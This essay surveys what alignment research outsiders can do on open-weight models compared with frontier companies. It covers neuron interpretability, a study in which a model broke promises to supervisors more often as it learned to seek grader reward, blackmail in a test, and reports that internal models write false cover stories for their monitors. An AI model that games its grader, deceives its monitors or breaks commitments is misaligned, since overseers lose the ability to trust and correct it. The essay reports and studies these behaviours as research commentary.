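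| Would a company's strongest internal model misbehave? | No | Not for outsiders | Not if the model hides it | Unclear, because open models are less capable |

### Interpretability on open models

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from its parameters and activations. One basic question is whether a single neuron, a small unit that responds more or less strongly to each token, has a meaning a person can state. For years, many researchers thought most neurons didn't. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

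In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By a preliminary estimate, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far to include weak activations. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

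On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used another open-weight Alibaba model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's loss (its error in predicting text) by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write plain-language descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

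Two weeks later, Anthropic published its own study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded to two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron was helping the model produce the name "John" (the password cracker is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

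Both studies suggest that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had assumed, but the Anthropic result doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. Cammarata estimated how many neurons have one main job across all the text they respond to, while Shone and Dunlap counted how often a neuron does two unrelated jobs at the same moment. A neuron could do unrelated jobs in different texts without ever doing two at once.

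A university could have done much of this work, because anyone can download the Qwen and Llama models. Jasmine Shone did the Anthropic research as a fellow, not a permanent employee. Earlier work also came from outside the frontier developers. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can provide as compact a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do.

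Outsiders can also check such claims quickly. Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from a single model, and 18 days after its publication, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which leaves about twenty times as many for someone who wants to read them all.

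Open access lets universities take part in interpretability research from outside the companies, but it doesn't mean they will do most of it. Companies also work on the topic. Goodfire is one, and in Delaney's count of the frontier developers' safety papers, interpretability had almost twice the share that robustness had.

Only the developers of closed models, whose designs are secret, can find out whether the methods work on those models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know, but expects that at least some of the methods would work.

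Some interpretability research is now moving towards closed models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term project to understand neural networks fully, but now does more work on catching and explaining misbehaviour in the company's own models. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less.

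Outsiders can't examine Claude's internals, but they can develop and test interpretability tools on other models. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Another group could test either finding on public models before a developer relied on the same method for a closed one.

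### Research on training needs the developer's records

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way, so nobody can tell them apart by reading ordinary answers.

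In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. The more the two copies' behaviour differed, the more it depended on their beliefs about the grader.

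They did this with an earlier and a later version from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is strong evidence that the later version paid more attention to the grader in this task. The average across 14 coding tests also rose during training, although the trend was stronger in some than in others. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't show how often the public product would break a promise.

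An outsider with an ordinary account couldn't have done the experiment. It needed two things only OpenAI could provide: several versions of o3 taken from one training run before any safety training, and the ability to train each of them further.

Researchers elsewhere could have done part of the study, because it also tested gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, and a copy trained to cheat on tests. Learning what the grader would reward shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating copy's by 86. But a model deliberately trained to cheat may differ from one that learned to cheat during ordinary training, which was the main concern with o3.

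The obvious substitute for o3 is Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI published versions of it from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo during a training course. The effect didn't appear. An individual can therefore run this kind of experiment when a developer publishes the right versions. Højmark's group may still be right, because Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce reward-seeking, or the replication may have missed something. Someone would need access to o3 to find out which explanation is right.

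### The theory can come from a university

The mathematics of how training spreads a habit doesn't depend on secret models. At Cambridge, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied why reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even when the reward has nothing to do with it. Their formula for the change in a single training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

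T is the average level of the trait across the model's answers, and s is how strongly a particular answer shows it. ω is the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. E is the average over answers from the model before the step. Δs is the change in an answer's trait score, which is zero for a trait visible in the text because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

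Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering. If a training step makes each flattering answer 20% more likely and every other answer 20% less likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the flattering share rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if the grader isn't checking for flattery, as long as flattering answers get higher scores for other reasons. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it to describe how traits spread by natural selection.

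Soubki's group tested the formula on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The formula closely matched the measured change. Each run used only 1,600 training questions, so most university groups could afford to do this.

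Brown and Young (2026), also at Cambridge, studied a related question at a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained AI agents on more than 100 different training sequences and observed what the agents did in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Such a study needs many training runs, so it is practical only with models or agents that take little compute to train.

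A mixed group published a theory similar to Soubki's a few weeks later. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, presents a formal framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Four of the seven authors work at Apollo, and the other three are from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. None lists a university. Frontier developers get two-sevenths of the credit on a fractional count and none on a lead-author count. According to the post, its broader judgements about AI risk are those of the Apollo authors and not necessarily of the others.

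Two groups thus reached similar ideas at nearly the same time, one of them without a developer's help. Both can test a theory on open models, but to use it to explain a tendency in a particular Claude or GPT model, they need records of how that model changed during training.

Research on training data has the same problem. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind investigated odd behaviour in a partly trained version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. They compared Gemini's training with Olmo's and traced these two behaviours largely to the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some sets of prompts, deleting the examples didn't remove the behaviour, but having a different model answer the same prompts did. Nobody outside Google could have run this test on Gemini's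 training data.

Whether outsiders can trace a model's behaviour to its training data depends on what the developer releases. They can when the developer publishes everything. The Allen Institute (Ai2) reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used Ai2's open data and software to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes.

Cost may become a bigger obstacle. In a talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that full post-training, the training that follows the text-prediction stage, is quickly becoming too expensive for outsiders to do at the frontier. Lambert, who heads Trillium Labs, thinks enough money could solve this and sees many important gaps in open research that others could fill.

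### How connected are the developers to everyone else?

Højmark's study shows how much outsiders can gain from working with a developer. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, examines how common such collaboration is. It maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, written by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers per institution, but elite universities scored much higher on connections to other well-connected institutions. A paper written entirely within Anthropic adds to its total without adding any connections. The overall pattern agrees with Strauss and colleagues' finding that companies kept more of the credit for their safety papers than universities did.

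Much of the contact between sectors depends on a small number of people. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the collection, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors for linking groups that would otherwise be far apart. Most authors with more than one affiliation had moved in mid-career, not straight from graduate school into a company or nonprofit.

The method partly produces that result. People with several papers have more chances both to link groups and to change employers, so people who moved between sectors would be overrepresented in the top group even if moving made no difference. The top group must also be smaller than a quarter of the authors, since 10% of the authors is about 180 people, too few to be 60% of a full quarter (about 450). This is presumably because most authors appear on only one paper, link nobody and tie for last place.

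Readers who commented on the study thought 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including papers from several fellowship programmes and similar organisations would bring in 400 to 500. Another objected to how the students chose the papers. The students picked them by hand, starting with famous papers and checking their choices against reading lists, to capture what people in the field see as its most important work. This could leave out a lot of ordinary university research, including many jailbreak papers.

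The comments also pointed out that a fellow may do a project with a mentor at a company but list the university where they are studying, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students accepted this and said they would check how often it happens. The AI Safety Research Tracker has nearly the opposite problem, since it favours the fellowship programmes. The students also agreed that they should repeat the analysis with a larger and less selective collection.

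The students compare AI safety to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but stay independent. The o3 study fits this description fairly well, but it also shows that the exchange is unequal when only one side has the model.

### What if the strongest models stay inside?

Mills (2026) reported in the November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but some of what the unreleased models can do is public. One of them, a research version of Claude, was behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented.

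The history of jailbreak research can be read as evidence that outsiders can keep doing a large share of alignment research as a whole. The interpretability work and the Cambridge papers support this reading. If companies kept their strongest models internal, outsiders could still write such papers using Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They could keep publishing most of the papers while the models they study fall further behind the ones that matter most. How serious this is depends on how similar the open models are to the strongest ones. A flaw in reinforcement learning itself would probably affect both, but a flaw that appears only in very capable models wouldn't show up in the open ones.

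A more pessimistic view is that jailbreaks were an exception because companies sold access to their best models. The o3 study supports this, and the Axios report suggests that even that exception could shrink. Ordinary customers can't attack a model that a company never releases. They could still test weaker public models, and customer misuse would matter less for the unreleased one. But employees could still misuse it, and as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

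This view overstates the importance of public access to closed models, though. Outsiders made progress in studying neurons without access to Claude or ChatGPT, because they could use models with open weights. A company could also support outside research on training by releasing old versions of a model with some of its training data, as the Allen Institute does. What outsiders can study depends partly on what companies choose to share, as well as on the nature of the questions.

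Shares of papers may also be a poor guide because the most important data and systems stay inside companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) shows how publication counts can mislead. It used titles to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 entries in DeepMind's list of papers. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell over time, but perhaps only because the company began to publish more about its products. The count also treats a blog post and a research paper as equal, although they can represent very different amounts of work.

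The Axios report gives this last view the most support. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If they are right, this is one of the most important findings in alignment, and outside researchers can't examine it by asking a public chatbot. Embedded assessors can see some of this evidence, but there are few of them, and the companies choose them.

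Companies can have full access to a model without knowing how to make it safe. According to Mills, researchers haven't found technical ways to control the most advanced models, and some insiders doubt that the problem can be fixed. The companies have the best evidence about what goes wrong, but an outsider working on a small open model could still find a solution.
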